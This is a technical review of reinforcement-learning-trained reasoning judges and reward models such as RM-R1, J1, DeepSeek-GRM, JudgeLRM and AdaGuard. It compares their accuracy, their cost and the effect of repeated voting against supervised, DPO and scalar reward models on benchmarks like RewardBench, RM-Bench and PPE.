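Chen and colleagues tested how reasoning length affects accuracy in RM-R1 by limiting how many tokens the judge could write. They trained separate copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, keeping the data and other settings the same. Each judge was then tested under the limit it had trained with. Otherwise, a judge that usually writes 4,000 tokens would often hit a 512-token limit before reaching a verdict. The average score on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose clearly with the limit.

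J1 seems to be evidence of the opposite. Most pairwise versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge settled at about 500 tokens during training, although Whitehouse and colleagues allowed up to 4,096. The pointwise judge settled at 300 to 400 because it has no second answer to compare.

The two findings are compatible because the papers tested different things. RM-R1 varied the limit on reasoning length for a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, so a low limit forced the model to reason more briefly than it had learned to. J1 started from an ordinary chat model, and GRPO can only reinforce lengths that the model sometimes produces. J1's training pairs also did little to reward longer reasoning, since a judge can often settle them by checking which answer fits the request. J1's training ended at 500 tokens, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not also train it to write 2,000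 tokens and compare the results.

Longer reasoning does not improve accuracy by itself. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for more varied word choice (an entropy bonus), J1 tended to write longer but more repetitive judgments, and its accuracy fell on all six test sets. A small bonus for longer reasoning also did not raise JudgeLRM's agreement with human labels.

Longer reasoning can even coincide with much less accurate verdicts. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that checks requests against safety policies, at three levels of reasoning effort. Average output rose from 199 tokens at low effort to 570 at medium and 1,600 at high, while F1 fell from 90.5 to 90.0 and then to 82.0. The extra reasoning may have led the model to abandon correct verdicts, or some outputs may have hit a length limit before the verdict.

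### Adding up several judgments

DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles and a new critique each time it judges a set of answers, so its scores vary from one judgment to the next. Liu and colleagues combine $k$ judgments by adding the scores. If judgment $j$ gives answer $i$ the score $S_{i,j}$, the answer's final score is

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

and the answer with the highest total wins. They call this voting, although it differs from a show of hands because a large gap counts for more than a small one. It also gives a finer scale. One judgment can give an answer only ten different scores, from 1 to 10, while three judgments can give it any total from 3 to 30, so ties become rarer.

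The table illustrates this with the two programs that DeepSeek-GRM judged three times. The last column is a hypothetical case in which the third judgment is badly wrong.

| | Correct program | Faulty program | Invented third judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment 1 | 9 | 5 | |
| Judgment 2 | 10 | 7 | |
| Judgment 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 for the correct program, 10 for the faulty one |
| Total | 27 | 20 | 21 for the correct program, 22 for the faulty one |

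The tie does no harm with the real scores, but with the invented ones, a single bad judgment outweighs two good ones and the faulty program wins by a point.

Liu and colleagues guard against this with a meta reward model, which rates the judgments and discards the weakest before the vote. It is a scalar reward model built on Gemma-2-27B. For each judgment it estimates a probability $q$ that the judgment picked the right answer, and training minimises

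$$-\big[c\log q+(1-c)\log(1-q)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the judgment matched the label and 0 if it didn't. The training examples include judgments by DeepSeek-GRM itself, so the meta model learns from the kind of text it will later have to filter. In the invented case, if it discards the third judgment, the correct program wins by 19 to 12.

By default, the meta model keeps the half of the judgments it rates highest. With 32 judgments, average accuracy over the four benchmarks is nearly the same whether it keeps 16 (72.8%) or 8 (72.7%). Keeping only the top-rated judgment gives 71.5%, still slightly more than the 71.0% from adding up all 32.

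That last result suggests that the meta model does more than filter out careless judgments. Knowing which answer is better makes it easier to tell whether a judgment is right, so the meta model may partly act as a second judge. The filter helped most on PPE Correctness, where it scored 2.8 points higher than plain voting. An ordinary scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained also did much better there than DeepSeek-GRM, at 66.7% against 59.8%.

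### How much does voting gain?

DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9% with a single judgment from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. With 32 sampled judgments, it averages 71.0%, a gain of 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta model. The gain without the meta model is 3.1 points when measured against one randomly sampled judgment, which averages 67.9%, but a developer who wants only one judgment can use greedy decoding instead.

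The results for other judges also depend on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues built the judges compared here on Gemma-2-27B, including CLoud, which writes a critique and then outputs a number through a separate layer, as a scalar model does.

| Judge | One random judgment | One greedy judgment | Eight combined | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-judge | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | −0.2 |
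| CLoud | 68.5 | 68.7 | 68.8 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, warm start only | 67.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta model | | 69.9 | 72.0 | +2.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their training makes a judge benefit more from repeated sampling. The gains over a random judgment support this, but reinforcement learning barely raises the gain over the greedy judgment, from 0.5 to 0.7 points. CLoud gains little on either measure because its score hardly changes even when its critique does.

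Most of DeepSeek-GRM's gain from repeated judging comes on RewardBench. With 32 judgments, its accuracy rises by 2.5 points on RewardBench and by 0.6 on each part of PPE, and it stays at 69.0% on RMB. The four scores with 32 judgments average 70.8%, slightly less than the overall figure in the paper. Liu and colleagues also found that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter judge, but they tested this only on RewardBench, where repeated judging helped most.

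Whitehouse and colleagues compare repeated sampling with greedy decoding. They take the most common verdict from 32 judgments for the pairwise judges and average 32 scores per answer for the pointwise judges.

| J1 | PPE, one greedy judgment | PPE, 32 combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 59.8 | 61.3 | +1.5 |
| 70B, pairwise | 69.6 | 70.4 | +0.8 |
| 8B, pointwise | 54.5 | 60.4 | +5.9 |
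| 70B, pointwise | 57.8 | 70.0 | +12.2 |

The smaller pairwise judge uses about 16,000 tokens to make 32 judgments of 500 tokens each, which raises its accuracy by 1.5 points. The gain varied by subject and was 6.6 points on mathematics, where a calculation error in one judgment may not recur in the next, but only 0.3 on the votes of Chatbot Arena users.

The pointwise judges gain far more because single scores often tie. On PPE Correctness, the larger one rises from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking ties at random would have raised its starting accuracy to 71.9%, so about seven of those ten points come from breaking ties and three from better judging. After 32 samples, it does about as well on PPE as the pairwise judge. A developer who needs separate scores for many answers should therefore plan to sample several judgments of each.

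### Random errors and shared bias

Voting turns a judge's usual verdict into its final one. If each judgment of a pair is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3.$$

| One judgment right | Majority of three right | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
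| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments improves accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets right, but reduces it on pairs the judge usually gets wrong. Suppose a judge favours the longer of two answers in 80% of its judgments, whatever their quality. When the shorter answer is better, a single judgment is wrong 80% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong 98% of the time. The majority verdict also looks more trustworthy than a single judgment, because most of the votes agree.

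With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than not. The larger pairwise J1 gains little from voting on PPE, which suggests that it repeats most of its mistakes from one vote to the next, though in some of these cases the label will be wrong or debatable.

A bias averages out if the relevant part of the input changes between judgments. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample, so a preference for the first position helps each answer about equally often. Length and confident tone cannot be shuffled this way. A different model can help because it may have different biases, but DeepSeek-GRM's meta model has the same base model and source of labels as DeepSeek-GRM.

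### A second look at the same answers

Independent judgments can't build on one another. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, a project at NVIDIA, trained a judge to write two passes instead, with the second depending on the first. They call it a branch-and-rethink model:

1. In the first pass, the judge picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety, and notes specific problems in each answer.
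2. In the second pass, it rereads the answers with these problems in mind, weighs correctness above presentation where the task calls for it, and gives a verdict.

One paper argues that a judge that considers everything at once examines nothing in depth. On RM-Bench, the paper's judge picked 2.5 criteria on average, and it chose safety for 91% of the safety questions.

Both passes receive the same reward, which is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for malformed output. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format checks, the judge began to skip its reasoning and write only the verdict. But in GRPO, such a large penalty can make wrong verdicts more probable until the judge reliably follows the format. For example, if five of eight judgments are right, two are wrong and one is malformed, the mean reward is −15, so the advantages are +0.46 for right verdicts, +0.15 for wrong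 ones and −2.62 for the malformed one.

Jiao and colleagues' judges average 82.6% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB with 8 billion parameters and 84.2% with 14 billion, while RM-R1 reaches at most 81.5% with 32 billion. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pass, because Jiao and colleagues also started from the newer Qwen3 models and added the HelpSteer3 preference data.

Jiao and colleagues' ablations are better evidence. Without the second pass, the 14-billion-parameter judge lost 3.7 points on RMB. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points when the second pass followed a generic instruction to re-evaluate instead of the problems noted in the first. Judges trained with three or four passes also did worse on all three benchmarks than the one trained with two. More text alone therefore can't explain the gain from a second pass. The researchers suspect that further passes lead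 the judge to invent subtle errors or lose track of the original question.

With the second pass, the 8-billion-parameter judge takes 9.5 seconds per comparison on two H100 processors, compared with 5.1 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 10.3 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter version. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters takes 0.015 seconds.

### Learning when to reason

If reasoning helps only on some cases, a judge could learn to identify them. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One trained AdaGuard to do this. AdaGuard is a guardrail rather than a reward model. It reads a user's request and a list of policies, and decides whether the request violates each policy. In its adaptive mode, it first labels each policy as easy or hard for that request, then writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones.

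After supervised training, a variant of GRPO rewards AdaGuard for following its own label, and penalises it for skipping a case that an ensemble of other models found hard. Whenever AdaGuard reasons, the trainers also sample a verdict on the same case without reasoning. The reward for correctness depends on both verdicts:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
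| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 on hard cases, +0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Another model rates the quality of the reasoning and scales these rewards up or down, but good writing can't raise the reward for unnecessary reasoning.

For the version built on Google's Gemma4-E4B, the results over all the tests were:

| Mode | F1 | Tokens written | Seconds per request |
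|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.3 | 116 | 2.6 |
| Always reasons | 89.7 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| Decides for each policy | 90.3 | 669 | 7.5 |

The adaptive mode uses over a third fewer tokens than constant reasoning and loses no accuracy. But it still uses almost six times as many tokens as the mode without reasoning, and its F1 is one point higher. Reasoning helps mainly in hard cases. Before reinforcement learning, it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points on policies that were hard for the ensemble and made little difference on easy ones.

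Even when AdaGuard selected reasoning, the reasoning often made a correct verdict wrong. Late in training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and changed a correct one to a wrong one in about 17%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since two samples can differ even when reasoning has no effect.

The comparison with the unreasoned verdict keeps AdaGuard selective about when it reasons. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed it from the reward, the model was reasoning on nearly every policy by around step 60. With the comparison but no quality rating, the model reasoned on 25% of policies and its F1 on the individual policies was 78.1. With both, it reasoned on 37% and scored 80.0, about the same as the versions that always reasoned.

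## Do these judges beat judges trained by supervision?

They usually do, but few comparisons change only the training method. A supervised judge can be trained to output only a verdict. If a reasoning reward model beats such a judge, the cause may be reinforcement learning or the written reasoning. Judges trained on written judgments, through imitation or DPO, are a fairer comparison because they also write out their reasoning.

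### Against judges that output only the verdict

Chen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model behind RM-R1 in five ways:

| Training | Writes reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on 9,000 pairs | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Verdicts on all the data | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Warm start, then verdicts on all the data | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
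| Warm start only | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

RM-R1 leads the judge trained on all the verdicts by 3.8 points on average. The lead is 7.1 points on RMB and 3.7 on RM-Bench, but only 0.5 on RewardBench, or about 15 of 3,000 pairs.

The lead on RMB comes almost entirely from the warm start. When Chen and colleagues followed the warm start with training on verdicts, the score dropped from 72.0% to 65.4%, so the judge lost its advantage once it stopped writing out its reasoning. RMB's choices among several answers may also magnify small differences in accuracy. If a judge's accuracy on single pairs rises from 80% to 84% and its errors are independent, its chance of preferring the best of four answers to each of the other three rises from 51% to 59%.

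Reinforcement learning raises the warm-started judge's score on the other two benchmarks, by 2.4 points on RewardBench and 2.8 on RM-Bench. But it also trains the judge on 64,000 more pairs, while the warm start used fewer than 9,000. Training the warm-started judge on verdicts instead added 2.2 points on RewardBench, so the extra data could explain nearly all of the gain there. On RM-Bench it added only 0.4, so the 2.8-point gain is better evidence for reinforcement learning. A judge trained to imitate written judgments of all the pairs would show how much of the gains came from the extra data. Chen and colleagues didn't train one, and doing so would have taken about eight times as many judgments from Claude and o3.

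*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the two kinds of judge at five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge chose between two stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that the team trained on Reddit votes. It agrees with 79% of held-out votes. At every size, the reasoning judge trained with GRPO matched more labels than the judge trained to output the verdict. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two judges differ in training objective and response format. The ranking often reversed when they used the judges to train a writing model.

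### Against judges that imitate written judgments

Raychev and colleagues also used three methods to train the 4-billion-parameter model to reason. The model matched 60.0% of the labels before training and 60.7% after STaR, in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. It matched 64.7% after training to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO.

The gap of 18.5 points probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B hadn't trained on these labels, so the smaller model could learn little from its reasoning about which stories the labels mark as better. GRPO uses the labels directly. Training on verdicts without reasoning does too, and it also raised accuracy well above the untrained model's.

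The team added a bonus for judgments of pairs where the majority verdict was right in both orders, but the bonus can't explain the gain. It doubles the reward for every correct judgment in a group, which rescales the rewards but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

In J4R, Xu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They trained each judge from CompassJudger-7B on the same roughly 10,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the judgments for supervised training and DPO. The table compares these two methods with ordinary GRPO on a set with balanced labels. The averages assume that a judge whose choice changes with the order of the responses is right in one of the two orders.

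| Training | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, average of the two orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| Supervised | 42.9% | 61.4% | 33.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 62.4% | 38.8% | 54.0% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 53.6% |

On both benchmarks, the judge trained with GRPO gets the most pairs right in both orders, and supervised training makes the judge worse than it was before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's judgments were too unlike the judge's own and that the teacher's ability set a ceiling. But when accuracy is averaged over the two orders, all the judges score within about a point of each other on ReasoningJudgeBench, with the supervised judge slightly ahead. GRPO's 8.4-point lead over the supervised judge on pairs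 judged correctly in both orders therefore comes entirely from more consistent verdicts. On JudgeBench, GRPO also leads on average accuracy, by 3.9 points, but with only 350 pairs this could be chance.

Chen and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM with the same Qwen2.5 model after supervised training on the same GPT-4 data. On PandaLM, which has human labels, JudgeLRM scored 75.05 in F1 and 78.3% in agreement, while the supervised judge scored 67.98 and 73.6%. The 3-billion-parameter version led by 6.0 points in F1 and 7.1 in agreement.

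The two methods were much closer on JudgeLM's test set, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. JudgeLRM agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of pairs at both sizes, compared with 82.0% for the larger supervised judge and 83.6% for the smaller one. The supervised judges evidently learned to reproduce GPT-4's preferences almost as well, but what they learned carried over less well to human labels. The paper also reports that the smaller JudgeLRM leads its supervised counterpart by 9.6 points in F1 here. Since the two judges agree with GPT-4 almost equally often, the team may have averaged F1 differently for each.

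Part of JudgeLRM's lead over the supervised judge may also come from reasoning before it scores. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for study notes on the history of the United States. One answer repeats vague sentences, and the other lists dated events. The supervised judge gives both a 5, then explains that both are relevant and accurate. JudgeLRM reasons first and gives them 2 and 9, in line with all three human annotators. The supervised judge's reasoning can't improve its scores because it comes after them. Testing a supervised judge that reasons before scoring would show how much of the lead comes from this difference in order.

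Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-GRM had a smaller gain over the warm start alone. The gain was 1.1 points with greedy decoding and only 0.1 with one randomly sampled judgment.

A replication of J1's method in medicine had mixed results. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) altered correct answers to biomedical questions so that a formula or an answer key could supply each label. In one pair, both answers list the values needed to calculate how well a patient's kidneys work, but one gives a body weight of 52.7 kg instead of the correct 52.35 kg. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 48,000 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6, on about 27,000 pairs with GRPO, or on both in turn.

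Imitation followed by GRPO gave the best judge, with 81% of verdicts correct. Imitation alone did worse, and GRPO alone left the judge 6 points below the untrained model. The GRPO-only result conflicts with J1, in which the same Llama model improved without imitation first. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the judge needs some knowledge of the field before GRPO. They also trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain some of the difference. They have no usable results from a second base model, because their Qwen runs produced too many badly formatted outputs.

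### Against judges trained with DPO

The closest comparison with DPO is between J1 and the DPO-trained EvalPlanner, because Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's 22,000 synthetic pairs to train J1. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scores 69.6% on PPE, EvalPlanner 67.9% and the untrained Llama model 65.8%, so DPO achieved more than half of J1's improvement. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scores 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1%, which is slightly below the untrained model's 55.5%.

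The smaller J1 also wins on every other benchmark, by between 2.7 points (RewardBench) and 11.8 (JudgeBench). The larger one trails EvalPlanner on RewardBench, 93.3% to 93.8%, and leads by only 0.6 points on RM-Bench. It leads by 3.4 points (12 pairs) on JudgeBench and 3.9 points (8 pairs) on FollowBenchEval. Within PPE Correctness, its lead is largest on mathematics (4.3 points) and code (3.8), and smallest on general knowledge (0.6).

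The difference in prompts can't explain why the small J1 judge beat EvalPlanner. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained it with a prompt modelled on EvalPlanner's, it still scored 58.9% on PPE Correctness, against EvalPlanner's 52.8%. The more likely cause is that J1 kept learning from new judgments, while EvalPlanner learned from two batches collected in advance.

### How large are the gains?

The next table lists the main comparisons between judges with the same base model. For Xu and colleagues, it shows the results for ordinary GRPO because J4R's own method also targets position bias.

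| Judge | Rival | Test | Rival's score | With reinforcement learning | Gain | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Verdicts only | Three benchmarks | 77.4 | 81.2 | +3.8 | Written reasoning and a warm start |
| RM-R1, 32B | Warm start, then verdicts only | Three benchmarks | 77.8 | 81.2 | +3.4 | Written reasoning |
| RM-R1, 32B | Warm start | Three benchmarks | 79.2 | 81.2 | +2.0 | 64,000 more pairs |
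| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Warm start | Four benchmarks | 68.8 | 69.9 | +1.1 | Further training on 237,000 examples |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | GPT-4's judgments | PandaLM (F1) | 67.98 | 75.05 | +7.1 | Reasoning before the scores |
| JudgeLRM, 3B | GPT-4's judgments | PandaLM (F1) | 66.10 | 72.12 | +6.0 | Reasoning before the scores |
| Raychev and colleagues, 4B | Imitation of Qwen3-32B | Story pairs | 64.7 | 83.2 | +18.5 | Teacher not trained on the labels |
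| Xu and colleagues, 7B | Imitation of Llama-3.1-70B | JudgeBench | 42.9 | 52.0 | +9.1 | A teacher's judgments |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | DPO | JudgeBench | 46.6 | 52.0 | +5.4 | A teacher's judgments |
| J1, 8B | DPO (EvalPlanner) | PPE | 54.1 | 59.8 | +5.7 | Prompt |
| J1, 70B | DPO (EvalPlanner) | PPE | 67.9 | 69.6 | +1.7 | Prompt |

The comparisons by Whitehouse and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because in each one both judges reason and learn from the same pairs. The RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM rows with a warm start measure the gain from an extra stage of training, and supervised training on more judgments might also have produced that gain.

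When both judges reason, reinforcement learning beats supervised training by 1 to 2 points for models with 27 billion parameters or more, and by at least 5 points for models with 8 billion or fewer. These comparisons also differ in their tests and in the supervised judges used, so only J1 provides direct evidence that size affects the gain. Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1's improvement over the untrained model grew as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. That improvement includes the effect of the warm start, so it doesn't show whether the advantage over supervised training also grows with size.

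### Do the gains grow with the need for reasoning?

Chen and colleagues claim that JudgeLRM helps most on tasks that require reasoning to judge. They sorted 702 PandaLM comparisons into five categories and estimated the share in each that needs reasoning. The differences in F1 for the 7-billion-parameter models are:

| Category | Comparisons | Share needing reasoning | Supervised judge over untrained model | JudgeLRM over supervised judge | JudgeLRM over untrained model |
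|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 105 | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 | +15.2 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 | +10.1 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 | +16.4 |
| Everyday life | 190 | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 | +7.9 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 | +10.1 |

The paper's fitted line for JudgeLRM's gain is $0.2x-1.05$, where $x$ is the percentage needing reasoning. A category where $x$ is 10 points higher therefore tends to have a gain 2 points larger. The caption calls this trend negative, although the slope is positive. The text also gives the untrained model as the baseline, but the line fits only the gains over the supervised judge.

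The conclusion depends on the baseline. JudgeLRM's gains over the untrained model fall by about 0.2 points for each additional percentage point in the share of judgments that require reasoning. The figures therefore suggest that supervised training helps least where judging requires reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes up part of the shortfall. They don't show that reinforcement learning itself helps most there.

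The evidence for even that is weak. With 100 to 200 comparisons per category, chance can easily move a difference in F1 by three to five points, as much as the largest gain over the supervised judge. Such noisy figures would normally scatter widely, so the line's close fit ($R^2=0.95$) must be partly luck. The supervised judge's score is also used to calculate both trends, so if it happened to do unusually well on office work, that would raise its own gain there and lower JudgeLRM's gain over it.

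The estimates of which comparisons need reasoning are doubtful too. They come from ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as needing reasoning. The history notes got a 7. A comparison of two answers to the equation $x^3-4x^2+6x-24=0$ got only a 3. According to the explanation for that rating, checking the answers takes just basic arithmetic and $x=2$ is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4.

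Results on harder material don't support the claim either. On 35 PandaLM comparisons from the mathematics tool Wolfram Alpha, JudgeLRM was right 21 times and the supervised judge 17 times, but 35 comparisons are too few to establish a difference. When Xu and colleagues tested JudgeLRM on ReasoningJudgeBench, it judged 11.9% of pairs correctly in both orders, while the untrained Qwen2.5 model, with a different prompt, got 30.2% right by the same measure. JudgeLRM had persistent trouble with the output format in that test, so its score probably understates how well it judges.

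## Do they beat scalar reward models and general reasoning models?

Reasoning reward models tend to beat scalar models trained on similar amounts of data, though not on every kind of task. In mid-2025 a scalar model trained on far more data overtook them on the standard benchmarks. General reasoning models have also improved relative to them, and a 2026 model that was not trained as a judge now outscores the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 takes about 340 times as long per comparison as a scalar model of the same size, so a small lead in accuracy may not justify the extra time.

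### DeepSeek's scalar model on the same base

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM, from the same Gemma-2-27B model they used for DeepSeek-GRM. They used the preference data from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage, but left out examples with only one answer because the Bradley-Terry loss can't use them.

| Model (27B) | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
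|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (reasoning) | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Lead of the reasoning model | +4.3 | −3.6 | −6.9 | +11.1 | +1.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM's 1.3-point lead in the overall average combines four much larger differences that partly cancel. The largest, on RMB, comes entirely from the harmlessness pairs, where DeepSeek-GRM scores 76.1% and the scalar model scores 51.0%, about the same as chance. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the scalar model is ahead, 83.0% to 80.5%. If only the helpfulness half of RMB counted, the scalar model would lead the overall average by about two points.

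DeepSeek-GRM scores 50.1% on the code pairs in PPE Correctness, while the scalar model scores 68.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of questions and answers in reasoning tasks, whereas a judge has to examine the answers thoroughly and may not be able to. Even with 32 judgments and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reaches 63.2% on PPE Correctness as a whole, 3.5 points behind a single pass of the scalar model.

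Even the small overall lead is uncertain, because the paper's RewardBench figures are inconsistent. DeepSeek-BTRM's scores on the four parts of the benchmark average 87.1%, but its printed total is 81.7%. For DeepSeek-PairRM, a scalar model that takes both answers at once, the parts average 81.7% and the printed total is 87.1%. Someone apparently swapped either the two models' totals or their part scores. If the totals were swapped, DeepSeek-BTRM also beats DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench, and the overall averages become 70.0% for DeepSeek-BTRM and 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM.

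The training wasn't identical either, since DeepSeek-GRM also had a supervised stage that the scalar model didn't. And a pairwise judge that went through the same two stages as DeepSeek-GRM averaged only 67.8%, below the scalar model. DeepSeek-GRM has a clearer advantage in finding errors in single answers. It scores 72.2 on the ReaLMistake benchmark, where guessing would score 50, and the scalar model scores 69.3. But only DeepSeek-GRM had trained on single answers.

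### A second matched test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples to judge in two modes. In the fast mode, which they trained with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss, the model reads both answers and gives its verdict as the first token. Like a scalar reward model, this mode needs only a single pass, but it compares two answers instead of scoring each one. In the slow mode, which they trained with GRPO, the model reasons before giving its verdict.

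| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fast training, fast verdict | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 | 77.4 |
| 8B, GRPO only, reasoning | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| 8B, fast training then GRPO, reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| 4B, fast training, fast verdict | 86.0 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| 4B, GRPO only, reasoning | 89.8 | 85.0 | 55.1 | 76.6 |
| 4B, fast training then GRPO, reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |

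The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because each model went through one stage of training. The reasoning model scores about three points higher on average, with the whole gain coming from RM-Bench and JudgeBench. After GRPO alone, the smaller model often failed to reach a definite verdict on JudgeBench, which erased the advantage of reasoning. Training the fast verdict first fixed this and helped the larger model too, so it works as a kind of warm start that needs no written judgments.

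Wu and colleagues also combine the two modes. The model gives a fast verdict and reasons only if two measures of its confidence are both low. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B, and the other reflects whether probability is going to unrelated tokens. At 8 billion parameters, this saved 22.5% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy. The saving was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where the model was seldom confident in its fast verdict.

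### The rankings of 2025

Most published comparisons are much looser. The ranking in RM-R1, by Chen and colleagues, lists the following results, among others:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B (distilled) | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
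| RM-R1, 7B (Qwen2.5) | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| SteerLM-RM, 70B | Scalar | 88.8 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 | 64.3 |

The large RM-R1 beats the best scalar model by 2.7 points on average across three benchmarks. It trails on two of them but leads by 13 points on RM-Bench. That lead comes largely from mathematics, where RM-R1 scores 91.8% and the previous best model 73%, and from code, where the scores are 74.1% and 63%.

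Among small models the order reverses, with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model 3.6 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and JudgeLRM below every scalar model in the table. Jiao and colleagues interpret JudgeLRM's result as a sign that naive reasoning needs enough scale to work. Scale can't be the whole explanation, since RM-R1 scores almost ten points higher than JudgeLRM at the same size.

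The rankings don't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in nearly everything else. For instance, INF-ORM starts from Llama 3.1, while the top RM-R1 model starts from a Qwen2.5 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Pan and colleagues note more generally that the training algorithm, data and decoding all confound the effect of a reward design.

The same model can get different scores on the same test. INF-ORM's RM-Bench score is 70.9% in RM-R1's table, 73.8% in Wu and colleagues' table and 75.4% in a table from the Chinese company Skywork. Using Skywork's figure would raise INF-ORM's average to 80.3% and reduce RM-R1's lead from 2.7 points to 1.2.

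### Does a reasoning model need training as a judge?

General reasoning models are trained to reason at length about mathematics, code and other problems, and they need only a prompt to compare answers. Whitehouse and colleagues tested several against J1. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B is the fairest comparison because it starts from the same Llama model as the larger J1. It was trained on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning instead of preference pairs.

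| Model | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 86.9 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 66.1 | 54.6 | 46.0 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 87.1 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 90.6 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 68.9 |

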